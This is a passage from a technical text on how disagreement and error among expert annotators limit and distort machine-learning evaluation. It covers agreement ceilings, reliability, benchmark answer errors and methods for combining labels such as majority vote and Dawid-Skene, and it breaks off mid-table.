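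Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided both problems with a simulation. Each case was a single number x, and each of two annotators independently labelled it positive with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each annotator labelled a different half of the 1,000 training cases, and both labelled the same 100 test cases. A simple model trained on the 1,000 labels had an average kappa of about 0.35 with the annotators, compared with 0.16 between the annotators themselves.

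A model can agree with expert annotators more often than they agree with each other. If annotators independently label a case positive 70% of the time, two of them give it the same label 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that has learned to always give the more common answer, "positive", matches each annotator 70% of the time. The model is consistent, so only the annotator's lapses can reduce their agreement, whereas either person's lapses can reduce agreement between two annotators.

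The same thing happens when questions have a right answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, two experts who are each right with probability p, and a model that is right with probability m. If all their errors are independent, then

(model's agreement with an expert) − (experts' agreement with each other) = (2p − 1)(m − p)

If the experts do better than guessing, a model agrees with them more often than they agree with each other exactly when it is more accurate than they are. Two experts who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of cases. A model that is right 95% of the time agrees with each expert on 86% of cases, and a perfect model agrees with each on 90%.

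One limit on a model's score requires no assumptions about errors. A model can match both experts when they agree, but at most one when they disagree. If two experts agree on a share A of the cases, the model's average agreement with them can't exceed (1 + A)/2. For example, if the experts agree on 82% of cases, the limit is 91%.

### When the model falls short of the experts' agreement

In a second set of simulations, Richie and colleagues varied how consistent the annotators were, how far their thresholds differed, whether they used information that the model lacked, and whether the model's answers were partly random. The model's score was higher than the annotators' agreement with each other in 46 of 54 combinations. Its lead was larger when the annotators' thresholds differed, because it learned a threshold between the two and so was closer to each annotator than they were to each other.

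All eight failures involved missing information. In seven of them, the model's answers were also partly random. In the eighth, the annotators were very consistent, shared a threshold and relied heavily on information the model lacked. A model that reads scans could be in this position if the radiologists who labelled them also knew the patients' histories. But a small amount of missing information had little effect. In the setting that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, with slightly different thresholds and a kappa of 0.61 between annotators, the model still scored higher.

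These simulations left out shared errors. In the earlier example, where half of each expert's errors fall on the same cases, two experts with 90% accuracy agree on 90% of cases, and a perfect model matches each of them on 90%. If they share more than half of their errors, they agree with each other more often than a perfect model agrees with either of them. A model could then match their level of agreement only by copying some of their mistakes. A score below the experts' agreement therefore doesn't prove that the model is less accurate than they are.

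Belief in the ceiling can also lead researchers to waste money on new datasets they don't need. Richie and colleagues describe how Hill and others built a new word-similarity dataset, SimLex-999, partly because models' scores on the older ones had reached the level of agreement between human annotators. Researchers might still have been able to use the older datasets to tell better models from worse ones.

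### The ceiling that reliability sets

For scores on a scale, statisticians can calculate the real ceiling. Suppose each expert's score is the true score plus an independent random error, and the reference score Y is the average of several experts' scores. The reliability of Y, written ρ, is the variance of the true scores T divided by the variance of Y. A perfect model predicts T for every case. Because the errors are unrelated to T, the covariance of T and Y is simply the variance of T, so the perfect model's correlation with the reference is

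Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(Y)) = √(Var(T) / Var(Y)) = √ρ

Koo and Li's hypothetical spine measurements from the first section had a true variance of 9.6 and an error variance of 12.8, so two raters would correlate at 0.43. A perfect model would correlate at 0.65 with one rater, 0.77 with the average of two and 0.89 with the average of five.

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) applies this to essay-grading software, which researchers usually judge by quadratic weighted kappa. This metric penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Uto shows that its ceiling is also about √ρ if the model's scores have the same average and spread as the reference scores. He adds a second benchmark, √(ρ₁ρ), where ρ₁ is the reliability of a single rater. A model would reach this score if its errors were as large as one rater's, so the benchmark suits a school that wants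 to replace one of two graders.

The table shows his results for simulated essays with very noisy raters, for essays by English learners (the ELLIPSE dataset) and for essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP).

| Quadratic weighted kappa | Simulated essays | ELLIPSE | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters with each other | 0.482 | 0.501 | 0.754 |
| A model as noisy as one rater | 0.563 | 0.577 | 0.805 |
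| A perfect model (estimated ceiling) | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.926 |
| A standard neural network | – | 0.538 | 0.752 |
| A stronger published model | – | 0.685 | 0.817 |

Uto knew the true scores in the simulation and could therefore check the estimate. The true scores reached 0.797 against the noisy reference, close to the predicted 0.806. The ceiling and the raters' agreement were much closer when the raters were careful and made a sixth of the random error. The ceiling was then 0.991 and the agreement was 0.965.

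The raters' agreement on ELLIPSE was 0.501, and the standard network scored higher than that. A developer who treated 0.501 as the limit would have stopped there, but the stronger model reached 0.685. The comparison is approximate because the stronger model's developers divided the essays differently.

Uto warns that the real ceiling may be lower if raters share biases. In the spine example, if 4.0 of the error variance of 12.8 came from errors that both raters make on the same patients, the two raters would then correlate at 0.61, and the formula would put the ceiling for their average at 0.87. But a perfect model would reach only 0.73, and a model could reach 0.87 only by reproducing the shared errors. The formula estimates how well a model could predict the typical rater's opinion.

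### Other ways to estimate the ceiling

Uto's method needs the same number of ratings for every case and assumes that raters disagree equally about all of them. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, drops both requirements. His estimate of the ceiling is

√(1 − average error variance / variance of the average ratings)

Cumlin calculates the error variance separately for each item from the spread of its ratings, so each item needs at least three ratings. The ceiling can be tested because its square should equal the correlation between two independent panels rating the same items. He split the raters in four datasets into halves and found close matches in three of them, such as 0.798 predicted and 0.801 observed for one set of speech recordings. In the fourth, the prediction was too low (0.258 against an observed 0.297). Allowing for uneven numbers of ratings made a large difference for films, which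 had between 5 and 583 ratings each. The usual intraclass correlation put their reliability at 0.898, but the two halves of the raters correlated at only 0.728.

Cumlin then used the ceiling to examine a model that predicts how people will rate the quality of speech recordings. The model's correlation with the ratings was 0.873 overall, against a ceiling of 0.954. On clean recordings it fell to 0.621, but the ceiling was also lower, at 0.816, probably because clean recordings differ little in quality. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the model reached 0.392 against a ceiling of 0.701, which leaves much more room for improvement.

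Contradictory labels also limit scores in object detection, where a model must find and outline the objects in a photograph. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2025) estimate that such labels cap performance on LVIS, a widely used dataset, at between 62.6 and 67.5 out of 100. The best models were already near the top of that range. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst conclude that models are now powerful enough for current detection problems and that researchers should work on cleaner test data. The conclusion about test data is easier to accept, because a model near the ceiling may have learned the annotators' habits, and its score wouldn't show whether it had done that or found the objects correctly.

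When a question has two possible answers, the split among experts limits a model's score. If 70% of experts would call a slide atypical, a model that labels it atypical will disagree with 30% of them, and the other label would do worse. The average size of the minority across questions is therefore the lowest possible error against a randomly chosen expert, which statisticians call the *Bayes error*.

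Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, studied two problems with this estimate. The first is that small panels make it too low. If 70% of all experts would say "atypical", the minority on a panel of three averages 21%, not 30%, because the three are often unanimous by chance. With only one expert per case, the estimated error is always zero. They prove that when most cases are clear-cut, the bias shrinks quickly as the panel grows. For a set of photographs with about 50 labels each, they show that the bias is at most 0.3 percentage points.

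The other problem arises when the panel worked under different conditions from the people who made the reference labels. On those photographs, a real model had an error rate of 0.05%, below the supposed minimum. The panel had labelled shrunken images, while the original labels came from searches for full-sized ones. This problem can be corrected by adjusting the panel's shares to fit one reference label per case. If cases that 60% of the panel called "animal" have that reference label 95% of the time, the method replaces 60% with 95%. This works as long as the panel's shares put the cases in the right order, even if the percentages are wrong.

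Whether expert agreement limits a model's accuracy or only its measured score depends on why the experts disagree. If a scan leaves a 30% chance that a nodule is benign, no model that sees only the scan can be right about such nodules more than 70% of the time. If the scan settles the question and 30% of radiologists misread it, a model could be right every time and still lose points when scored against their labels.

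### Which kappa belongs in the formula

Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, offer a simple formula for the effect of unreliable diagnoses on a model with two possible answers:

acc = κ × acc₀ + (1 − κ)/2

Here acc₀ is the model's true accuracy and acc is its measured accuracy. κ is described as the kappa between raters, and (1 − κ)/2 as the share of cases that the experts mislabel.

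The formula is easy to check. If the reference is wrong at rate e and the model's errors are independent of it, the relation from the discussion of early stopping applies:

acc = (1 − 2e)acc₀ + e

This is the same as Schnack and Kahn's formula if κ = 1 − 2e. When the two classes are equally common, 1 − 2e is the kappa between an expert and the truth. Two experts who each make independent errors at rate e have a kappa of (1 − 2e)² with each other, as the first section showed. A developer who has only the kappa between experts therefore needs to put its square root into the formula.

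Schnack and Kahn cite the DSM-5 field trials, where kappa between clinicians was 0.46 for schizophrenia. With 0.46 in the formula, 27% of the diagnoses are wrong and a perfect model would score 73%. With the square root, 0.68, 16% are wrong and a perfect model would score 84%. Mistakenly using kappa instead of its square root also overstates the accuracy of real models. A measured accuracy of 70% would imply a true accuracy of 93% with kappa, but 79% with the square root.

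Even the corrected formula assumes that the classes are equally common and that the experts' errors are independent of the model's. Schnack and Kahn acknowledge that experts may make more mistakes on difficult cases, which their formula doesn't account for. Models probably make more mistakes on those cases too, and then experts and models will be wrong on the same cases more often than the formula assumes.

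### How a noisy reference changes rankings

A lower score would not matter much if every model lost the same amount. With two possible answers, a model's score is

score = 1 − r − w + 2s

where r is the share of cases on which the reference is wrong, w is the share on which the model is wrong, and s is the share on which both are wrong. The table applies this to a reference that is right 90% of the time.

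| Model | True accuracy | Score against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| Errors independent of the reference | 95% | 86% |
| Errors independent of the reference | 90% | 82% |
| Copies half of the reference's errors, makes no others | 95% | 95% |
| Copies every error in the reference, makes no others | 90% | 100% |

If every model's errors are independent of the reference's errors, the noise narrows the gaps between the models' scores but leaves them in the right order. A gap of five percentage points in true accuracy becomes a gap of four, so a developer needs more test cases to detect it. The order can change when some models share more of the reference's errors than others. The model that copies every error comes first in the table, although it is tied for last in true accuracy.

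A model trained on labels from the same experts who labelled the test set is the most likely to share the errors in the test labels. A model trained on biopsy results is therefore at a disadvantage when radiologists label the test set, even if it finds more cancers. In the experiment by Bernhardt and colleagues in the previous section, where the wrong test labels depended on the image, the less accurate network scored higher.

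### Recognising a model that is better than its graders

If a perfect model can score lower than a copy of the reference, a high score alone can't show that a model is better than the experts. Xu and colleagues propose a test that compares two limits. The first is the upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy, which the first section gave as the square root of their agreement rate. With more than two annotators, the test uses the average agreement rate across all pairs.

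The second is a lower limit on the model's accuracy. It assumes that when the reference is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. Since the model is also right whenever it matches a correct reference, it must be right at least as often as it matches the reference overall. If its match rate is higher than the upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator.

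Suppose three radiologists are each right on 90% of scans and make independent errors. Any two of them agree on 82% of scans, which puts an upper bound of 90.6% on their accuracy. Their majority vote is right on 97.2% of scans, and a model that is 95% accurate matches it on 92.5%, which is above the bound, so the model passes the test. If one radiologist's labels are the reference instead, even a perfect model matches only 90% of them and fails. The test therefore works much better with a panel than with a single expert.

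Xu and colleagues applied the test to published results on language tasks. One task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another. On 10,000 pairs, the annotators' limit was 87.9%, and the best model matched the reference on 91.9%. They calculated more than 99.9% confidence that this model was better than the average annotator. On 1,821 sentences that were either positive or negative in tone, the best model also passed, with 97.1% against a limit of 93.9%. But because this test set was smaller, the confidence was only 47% to 62%, depending on how it was calculated.

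The assumption about the model's errors is the weak point, because a model that copied every mistake in the reference would match it 100% of the time and pass easily. Xu and colleagues found that their assumptions held on two artificial tasks, in which people and models had to find the most common colour or shape in a picture. But those models learned from generated pictures with known answers, not from the annotators' labels. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of verified labels to check the assumptions on real tasks.

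When there are only two possible answers, a developer can find out whether a model is more accurate than the reference by verifying only the cases where the two disagree, because on the rest they are either both right or both wrong. The model is more accurate if it is right in more than half of the disagreements. If a model matches the radiologists on 920 of 1,000 scans, the developer needs biopsy results for 80 patients instead of 1,000.

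Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, studied ratings of classroom teaching on which even expert raters had very low reliability. One family of models achieved "super-human" results on every task by standard measures, but methods that accounted for the unreliable labels showed that the models relied on spurious correlations and that both the models and the human raters had racial biases. The same methods also identified tasks where these models could still cut the cost of human rating by 80% while reducing bias.

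### How many labels each test item needs

Most test sets have one to five labels per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) asked whether that is enough labels to show that one model is better than another. They fitted a simulator to real datasets, including one of 107,620 online comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They then simulated a near-perfect model and a slightly worse one, and calculated how often a statistical test would detect the difference.

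Even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, the researchers needed at least 25 ratings per item to compare the models by *mean absolute error*, the average distance between a model's score and the panel's average. For a fixed total number of ratings, using fewer items with more ratings each, sometimes as many as 100, was often better.

The best balance between more items and more ratings per item depends on the measure. Random error in the panel's average changes every distance between a model's score and that average, so mean absolute error benefits from more ratings per item. A measure that only counts how often each model comes closer to the panel is less sensitive to this error, because a small shift in the average rarely changes which model is closer. For that measure, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item.

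Few projects could afford 25 pathologists for each of 1,000 slides, and many won't need them. Homan and colleagues, who studied subjective ratings, treat the whole distribution of opinions as the right answer. But if a question has one right answer and experts make independent errors 10% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 97% of the time and a majority vote of five 99%. When experts make the same errors, adding more of them helps much less, and the money is better spent on outside evidence.

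### Errors in benchmarks written by experts

Developers of language models now face the same problem with questions that few people can answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. Its developers created it because leading models were scoring above 90% on popular tests. An expert supplied the reference answer to each question, and other experts reviewed it.

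Many of the answers appear to be wrong. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for research, checked the chemistry and biology questions and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Scale AI, one of the benchmark's developers, later ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%.

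A larger audit covered the whole benchmark. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, combined reviews by experts with repeated attempts by several language models. They sorted the questions into three groups:

| Result of the audit | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as published | 668 | 27% |
| Flawed, then corrected | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The middle row covers more than wrong answers, because Zhai and colleagues also looked for ambiguous questions, faulty explanations and errors of notation. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those items, they would make up roughly a quarter of the test, which is consistent with the two earlier estimates.

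The auditors worked at Alibaba, which develops language models, and they used models to flag suspicious questions and suggest corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but some corrections may still have moved the answers towards mistakes that models share.

The most recent large correction is to FrontierMath, a set of 350 difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its second version appeared on 12 June 2026. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original set in total. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

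This is expected when a question has many possible answers. A model that solves the problem correctly loses the point if the reference is wrong, and a model that fails is unlikely to give the same wrong number, so the errors lower every model's score by a similar proportion. Rankings are not always so stable. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, where correcting the questions and reference queries changed how the methods ranked.

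Some experts now use models to find their own mistakes before they publish a test. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop whose contributors wrote mathematics questions and then saw how five models answered them. Many contributors revised their questions after reading the replies, and some changed their reference answers. Writing out a full solution also exposed several errors. After the workshop, a language model reviewed every question, and the contributors rechecked those that no model had solved. A model's reply is most useful for finding errors when it differs from the expert's answer. If the models make the same mistake as the expert, the question appears solved, and the expert has little reason to check it again.

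## Combining several experts' labels into one

Developers who have several experts' labels for each case can count votes, have someone settle the disputes, or estimate how often each expert errs and calculate the most probable answer. Each method can produce labels that are more accurate than any single expert's if the experts don't all make the same mistakes. For training data, though, developers often do better to spend the money on new cases or to keep every label separate.

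### Majority vote

Suppose three experts each answer a two-way question correctly 80% of the time, and they make their errors independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and the same calculation gives 94.2% for five experts. The table shows how much these figures depend on the assumptions.

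| Accuracy of each expert | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Vote of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, independent errors | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 80%, half of the errors on the same cases | 86.9% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| 80%, all errors on the same cases | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 60%, independent errors | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 40%, independent errors | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

In the second row, every expert gets the same 10% of cases wrong, so even a huge panel can't be right more than 90% of the time. In the last row, most experts get the question wrong, and a larger panel makes the wrong answer more likely. Voting can also fail on a graded scale, as it did with the Glasgow consultants, whose votes favoured middle grades that the scoring rule never counted as correct.

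In *How Many Annotators Do We Need?*, Wilm, Bertram and colleagues (2020) tested how much voting helps a trained model. They asked 12 veterinary pathologists to search images of tumours from 50 dogs for *mitotic figures*, which are dividing cells that pathologists count to judge how aggressive a tumour is. The pathologists' totals ranged from 1,324 to 4,412. The researchers trained the same type of network on either one pathologist's labels or the majority vote of a random group, and scored it against the majority vote of all 12. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the network's detections that were right with the share of mitotic figures that it found.

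| Pathologists voting | Median F1 | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.726 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.749 | 0.017 |
| 7 | 0.756 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 0.763 | 0.008 |
| 11 | 0.763 | 0.010 |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from going from one pathologist to three. Voting also protected against a bad choice of expert, since the worst model trained on one pathologist's labels scored 0.625, while the worst trained on a random group of three scored 0.728. Selecting pathologists by how often they agreed with the majority made almost no difference for groups of three, with a median of 0.751 for the three who agreed most and 0.756 for the three who agreed least.

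The experiment probably understates what better labels can do. The network was simple, and models trained on one pathologist's labels levelled off at about 0.74 however good those labels were. But the reference labels came from the same 12 people, so a vote of 11 had an unfair advantage.

### Third readers, senior experts and discussion

A full vote requires every expert to label every case. Many projects save effort by having two experts label everything and calling in someone else only when they disagree.

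In *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection*, Aubreville, Wilm and colleagues (2023) combined three pathologists' labels on 503 tumour samples from people and dogs. One pathologist marked mitotic figures and lookalikes, and a neural network searched for candidates the pathologist had missed. A second pathologist then labelled every candidate without seeing the existing label. The two disagreed on 19.98% of about 26,300 cells. A third pathologist decided those cases, labelling 52.5% as mitotic figures and the rest as lookalikes.

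When there are two possible answers, this procedure gives the same labels as a majority vote of three, because a third opinion can't overturn two that agree. It needs an average of only 2.2 readings per cell instead of 3. But some labels are less trustworthy than others. Of the cells labeled as mitotic figures, 23% had the support of only two of the three pathologists, and a standard training program treats them the same as the rest.

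How many of the labels are wrong depends on why the pathologists disagreed. If they made mistakes independently and at the same rate, 20% disagreement means that each was wrong on about 11% of cells. The third pathologist would be right about 89% of the disputed cells, and about 3.5% of the final labels would be wrong. If the disputed cells were so ambiguous that the third pathologist was guessing, half of the disputed cells' labels would be wrong, which is 10% of the dataset.

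An almost even split is consistent with either slips or guessing. The project could learn more by having a fourth pathologist relabel the disputed cells. The third and fourth pathologists would agree on about 80% of them if the disputes came from slips, and on about 50% if everyone was guessing.

The even split is also an average across tumour types with very uneven splits. The third pathologist accepted 70% of the disputed cells in dogs' mast cell tumours but only 22% in dogs' soft tissue sarcomas, whereas guessing would have given about half in both. The disputed cells may have differed between the tumours, or the third pathologist may have used a different threshold from the others. In the second case, a model trained on this dataset learns one person's threshold for the hardest cells.

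A project can also send disputed cases to a more senior expert. Two experts who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree on the right answer in 64% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 4% and disagree in 32%. If a senior expert who is right 90% of the time settles the disputes, 92.8% of the final labels are right, compared with 90% if the senior expert labelled every case alone. The senior expert also reviews only about a third of the cases. However, nobody reviews the 4% that both experts got wrong.

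Discussion, unlike a vote, lets one expert point out a detail that the others overlooked. The senior pathologists in the breast biopsy study confirmed a tiny invasive cancer this way, and Google's retina specialists mostly raised their grades after talking.

Discussion can lead experts to conform. If two members of a panel always defer to the most confident one, three experts with 80% accuracy produce labels that are 80% accurate, instead of the 89.6% they would reach by majority vote with independent errors. The unanimous result hides the problem. If grades rise after a discussion, the reason could be that one expert noticed something the others missed, or that a persuasive one has a low threshold for high grades. Developers can limit the risk by collecting independent labels first, discussing only the disputes, and checking whether the same person usually wins.

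The next table compares how three projects settled disputes over mitotic figures. The competition described in *Assessment of algorithms for mitosis detection in breast cancer histopathology images* (2014) used a panel of two further observers. In *Are pathologist-defined labels reproducible?* (2020), Bertram, Veta and colleagues had the two original pathologists re-examine disputed cells together.

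| Project | Who settled the disputes | Disputed cells | Accepted as mitotic figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 competition | Two further observers | 1,389 | 37% |
| Bertram and colleagues, manual stage | The same two pathologists, together | 1,064 | 17% |
| Aubreville and colleagues | A third pathologist | about 5,250 | 52.5% |

The projects used different images, and in the competition one observer may have overlooked a cell that the other marked. Bertram and colleagues could make a closer comparison because an earlier team had labelled the same images using the panel procedure. Each team reached its own consensus, but they agreed on only 1,239 mitotic figures, or 54% of those that either team had accepted. A consensus among a few experts therefore doesn't guarantee that another group would reach the same one.

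A network trained and tested on the new labels had an F1 of 0.735, compared with 0.549 for one trained and tested on the original labels. Bertram and colleagues infer that the new labels are more consistent. The labels may not be more accurate, since consistent mistakes are also easy to learn. The network trained on the new labels did about as well as the other on the original test labels (0.555 and 0.549).

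### Estimating each expert's errors

A vote counts every expert equally, even one who misses half the cancers. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate each expert's error rates from the labels, without knowing the true answers.

In their model, every case has a true label that nobody observes, and every expert has a confusion matrix. With two classes, such as malignant and benign nodules, each matrix is determined by two numbers: s, the chance that the expert labels a malignant nodule "malignant", and f, the chance that the expert labels a benign one "malignant". The model assumes that the experts' answers are independent given the true label.

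If developers knew the error rates, they could calculate the probable labels, and if they knew the labels, they could count the errors. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) starts from a rough guess, usually the vote shares, and alternates between the two calculations:

- *Maximisation:* use the current label probabilities to estimate how common each class is and how often each expert errs.
- *Expectation:* use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each label for each case.

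Software such as *DawidSkene*, from the crowdsourcing company Toloka, repeats these steps until the estimates stabilize or it reaches a set number of rounds.

Suppose experts A, B and C label five nodules as malignant (M) or benign (B). The last column gives the result of one full round.

| Nodule | A | B | C | Vote share for "malignant" | Probability after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | M | M | 100% | 96% |
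| 2 | M | M | B | 67% | 87% |
| 3 | M | B | B | 33% | 27% |
| 4 | B | B | M | 33% | 13% |
| 5 | B | B | B | 0% | 4% |

The round begins with the maximisation step. The vote shares add up to 2.33 malignant nodules out of five, so the estimated share of malignant nodules is 0.467, and the other 2.67 nodules are benign. Expert A answered "malignant" for nodules 1, 2 and 3, which by their vote shares contain 1 + 0.67 + 0.33 = 2 malignant nodules and 1 benign one. A's s is therefore 2/2.33 = 0.857 and A's f is 1/2.67 = 0.375. The same calculation for the others gives:

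| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (labels a malignant nodule "malignant") | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.571 |
| f (labels a benign nodule "malignant") | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

The expectation step multiplies these rates together for each nodule. On nodule 3, only A answered "malignant":

- if it is malignant: 0.467 × 0.857 × (1 − 0.714) × (1 − 0.571) = 0.049
- if it is benign: 0.533 × 0.375 × (1 − 0.125) × (1 − 0.250) = 0.131

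The probability that it is malignant is 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.131), or 27%.

Nodules 3 and 4 each got one "malignant" vote out of three, but nodule 4's estimated probability of malignancy is only 13% because A, who rarely misses a malignant nodule, labelled it "benign".

With more rounds, the probabilities approach 100% for nodules 1 and 2 and 0% for the rest. These match B's answers, so B's estimated error rates approach zero. Five cases are far too few to show that B is infallible, so project teams should be suspicious of perfect scores from a small dataset.

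### Allowing for difficult cases

Dawid and Skene's model gives an expert the same error rates on an obvious nodule as on a faint one. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, a 2009 paper, introduced a model called GLAD that estimates the difficulty of each case as well as the ability of each annotator. The chance of a correct label is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the annotator's ability and 1/β is the difficulty of the case. An annotator with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 62% of the time when β is 0.25. An annotator with α = 0 is guessing, and one with a negative α tends to give the opposite of the right answer. GLAD also uses EM, estimating abilities and difficulties in one step and label probabilities in the other.

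In a simulation with 50 annotators and 1,000 images, GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for a majority vote. Half the images were easy, and annotators rarely got them wrong. On the hard ones, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. The paper reports 25 good annotators for every bad one, but with that ratio a majority vote would almost never have been wrong. The majority vote's 11.2% error rate instead fits 25 bad annotators for every good one.

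Dawid and Skene's model did worse than GLAD because it averaged each annotator's accuracy over easy and hard images. A bad annotator was right 77% of the time overall, so the model gave that annotator's vote about a third of the weight of a good one's, when the right weight on the hard images was about an eighteenth.

The gain on real data was smaller. Twenty online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, and two certified experts in facial expressions provided the reference labels. GLAD matched 78.1% of the reference labels and a majority vote matched 71.9%, a difference of ten photographs.

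*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) compared six models against a majority vote on four language datasets. The table gives their accuracy on the two datasets where the methods differed. One has 800 pairs of sentences with ten labels each, and the other has 5,892 phrases labelled by players of an online game.

| Method | Sentence pairs | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
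| Majority vote | 90% | 88% |
| One confusion matrix for everybody | 89% | 87% |
| Difficulty of each item, ignoring who answered | 89% | – |
| A confusion matrix for each annotator (Dawid and Skene) | 92% | 94% |
| The same, with each matrix pulled towards the group average | 93% | 89% |
| Each annotator sometimes right, sometimes guessing | 93% | 93% |
| Annotator ability and item difficulty | 93% | – |

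Taking into account who gave each label helped much more than modelling item difficulty. The difficulty models could not be fitted to the phrases at all, because each phrase had too few labels. Pulling each annotator towards the average worked badly on the phrases, probably because a few players were excellent and many were poor, so the average was not meaningful. On the smallest dataset, which had 177 items, Dawid and Skene's model was the worst at predicting held-out labels, which suggests that it had overfitted.

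None of these datasets used a panel of specialists. Much of the gain over a vote comes from discounting people who guess or always give the same answer, and a hospital panel has few of those. The gain would probably be smaller for a project with five competent pathologists.

### When combining labels fails

These models need enough labels per case. Two experts choosing between two classes can give four possible pairs of answers. The frequencies of those pairs must add up to 100%, so the data supply three independent numbers. Dawid and Skene's model has five unknowns: the share of malignant nodules and two error rates for each expert. Many different sets of error rates would fit the data equally well. Three experts supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, so three is the minimum unless the developers add assumptions. GLAD requires even more information because it adds an unknown for every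 case.

Experts who share training cause a worse problem, because more data won't solve it. Suppose A and B trained together and always give the same answers, which are right 80% of the time. C trained elsewhere, makes independent errors and is right 90% of the time. Dawid and Skene's model fits these labels best by treating A and B as never wrong and C, the best expert, as right only 74% of the time. The resulting labels are 80% accurate, the same as with a majority vote, but the model's estimated confidence in them is close to 100%.

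Researchers can drop the assumption that experts make errors independently. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (2025) models the correlations between experts and the outputs of trained classifiers, so that a hospital can predict a panel's majority vote after consulting only some of its members. This can save money, but the method still predicts the majority vote, which can be wrong when experts share the same mistakes.

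A majority can also be wrong on one kind of case and right on the rest. Suppose each expert is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the cases and 40% of the time on a second group, the remaining fifth, for an overall accuracy of 80%. A majority vote of three experts is right 84.8% of the time, and a vote of five 85.7%. Beyond five, accuracy falls towards 80%, because a large panel is almost certain to be wrong on the second group. GLAD can't represent that group, because under its formula a competent annotator never does worse than chance.

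Dawid and Skene's model can overrule a majority if the dissenting expert has usually agreed with the others on other cases. But it cannot distinguish a panel that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong, because swapping the meanings of "malignant" and "benign" throughout fits the labels equally well. Starting from the vote shares only favours the version in which the majority is usually right. Paun and colleagues resolved the ambiguity with a few verified items from each class. Verified cases can also be used to weight the experts (see the next section). If a panel contains groups with different standards, the assumption that each case has a single true label may be wrong.

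### More labels per case or more cases

A developer who can pay for 3,000 readings can label 3,000 scans once each or 1,000 scans three times each. If both classes have the same error rate *a*, a model needs about 1/(1 − 2a)² noisy cases to replace one correctly labelled case (see the discussion of two-class noise).

With experts who are right 80% of the time, a model needs 2.8 cases with one label each, or 2.8 readings, to replace one correctly labelled case. A majority vote of three experts cuts the error rate to 10.4%, so the model needs only 1.6 cases, but those take 4.8 readings. Single labels are therefore cheaper unless obtaining a scan costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a reading, in which case three labels per scan are cheaper. For a rare disease, more scans may not be available.

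This calculation assumes that the model averages over similar cases and does not memorise individual labels. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, ran simulations with different models, annotators and total numbers of labels. They assumed that annotators made independent errors, and they stopped collecting labels for a case as soon as one answer had a majority. With 500 labels in total from annotators who were right 75% of the time, simple linear models did best with one label per case. Flexible models such as decision trees did better with repeated labels, because they tended to fit wrong labels.

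Repeated labels helped most when annotators were right about 65% to 75% of the time. When annotators were excellent, single labels worked better because there were few errors to correct. When annotators were close to guessing, combining a few annotators' votes barely improved the labels.

A larger budget also favoured single labels. With decision trees and annotators who were right 75% of the time, repeated labels were better up to a budget of about 60,000 labels, and single labels were better beyond that. With annotators who were right 55% of the time, the switch came at about 4,000 labels. Few expert projects could afford 60,000 labels, so a small project with a flexible model may still benefit from second opinions. The simulations left out errors that annotators share, which neither strategy would remove.

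Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured how quickly extra labels lose their value. In three dialogue datasets where three people had labelled the emotion in each line, they predicted one person's label from the others'. The table shows how much each extra label reduced the prediction error, measured by log loss.

| Collection | One other person's label | A second person's label |
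|---|---|---|
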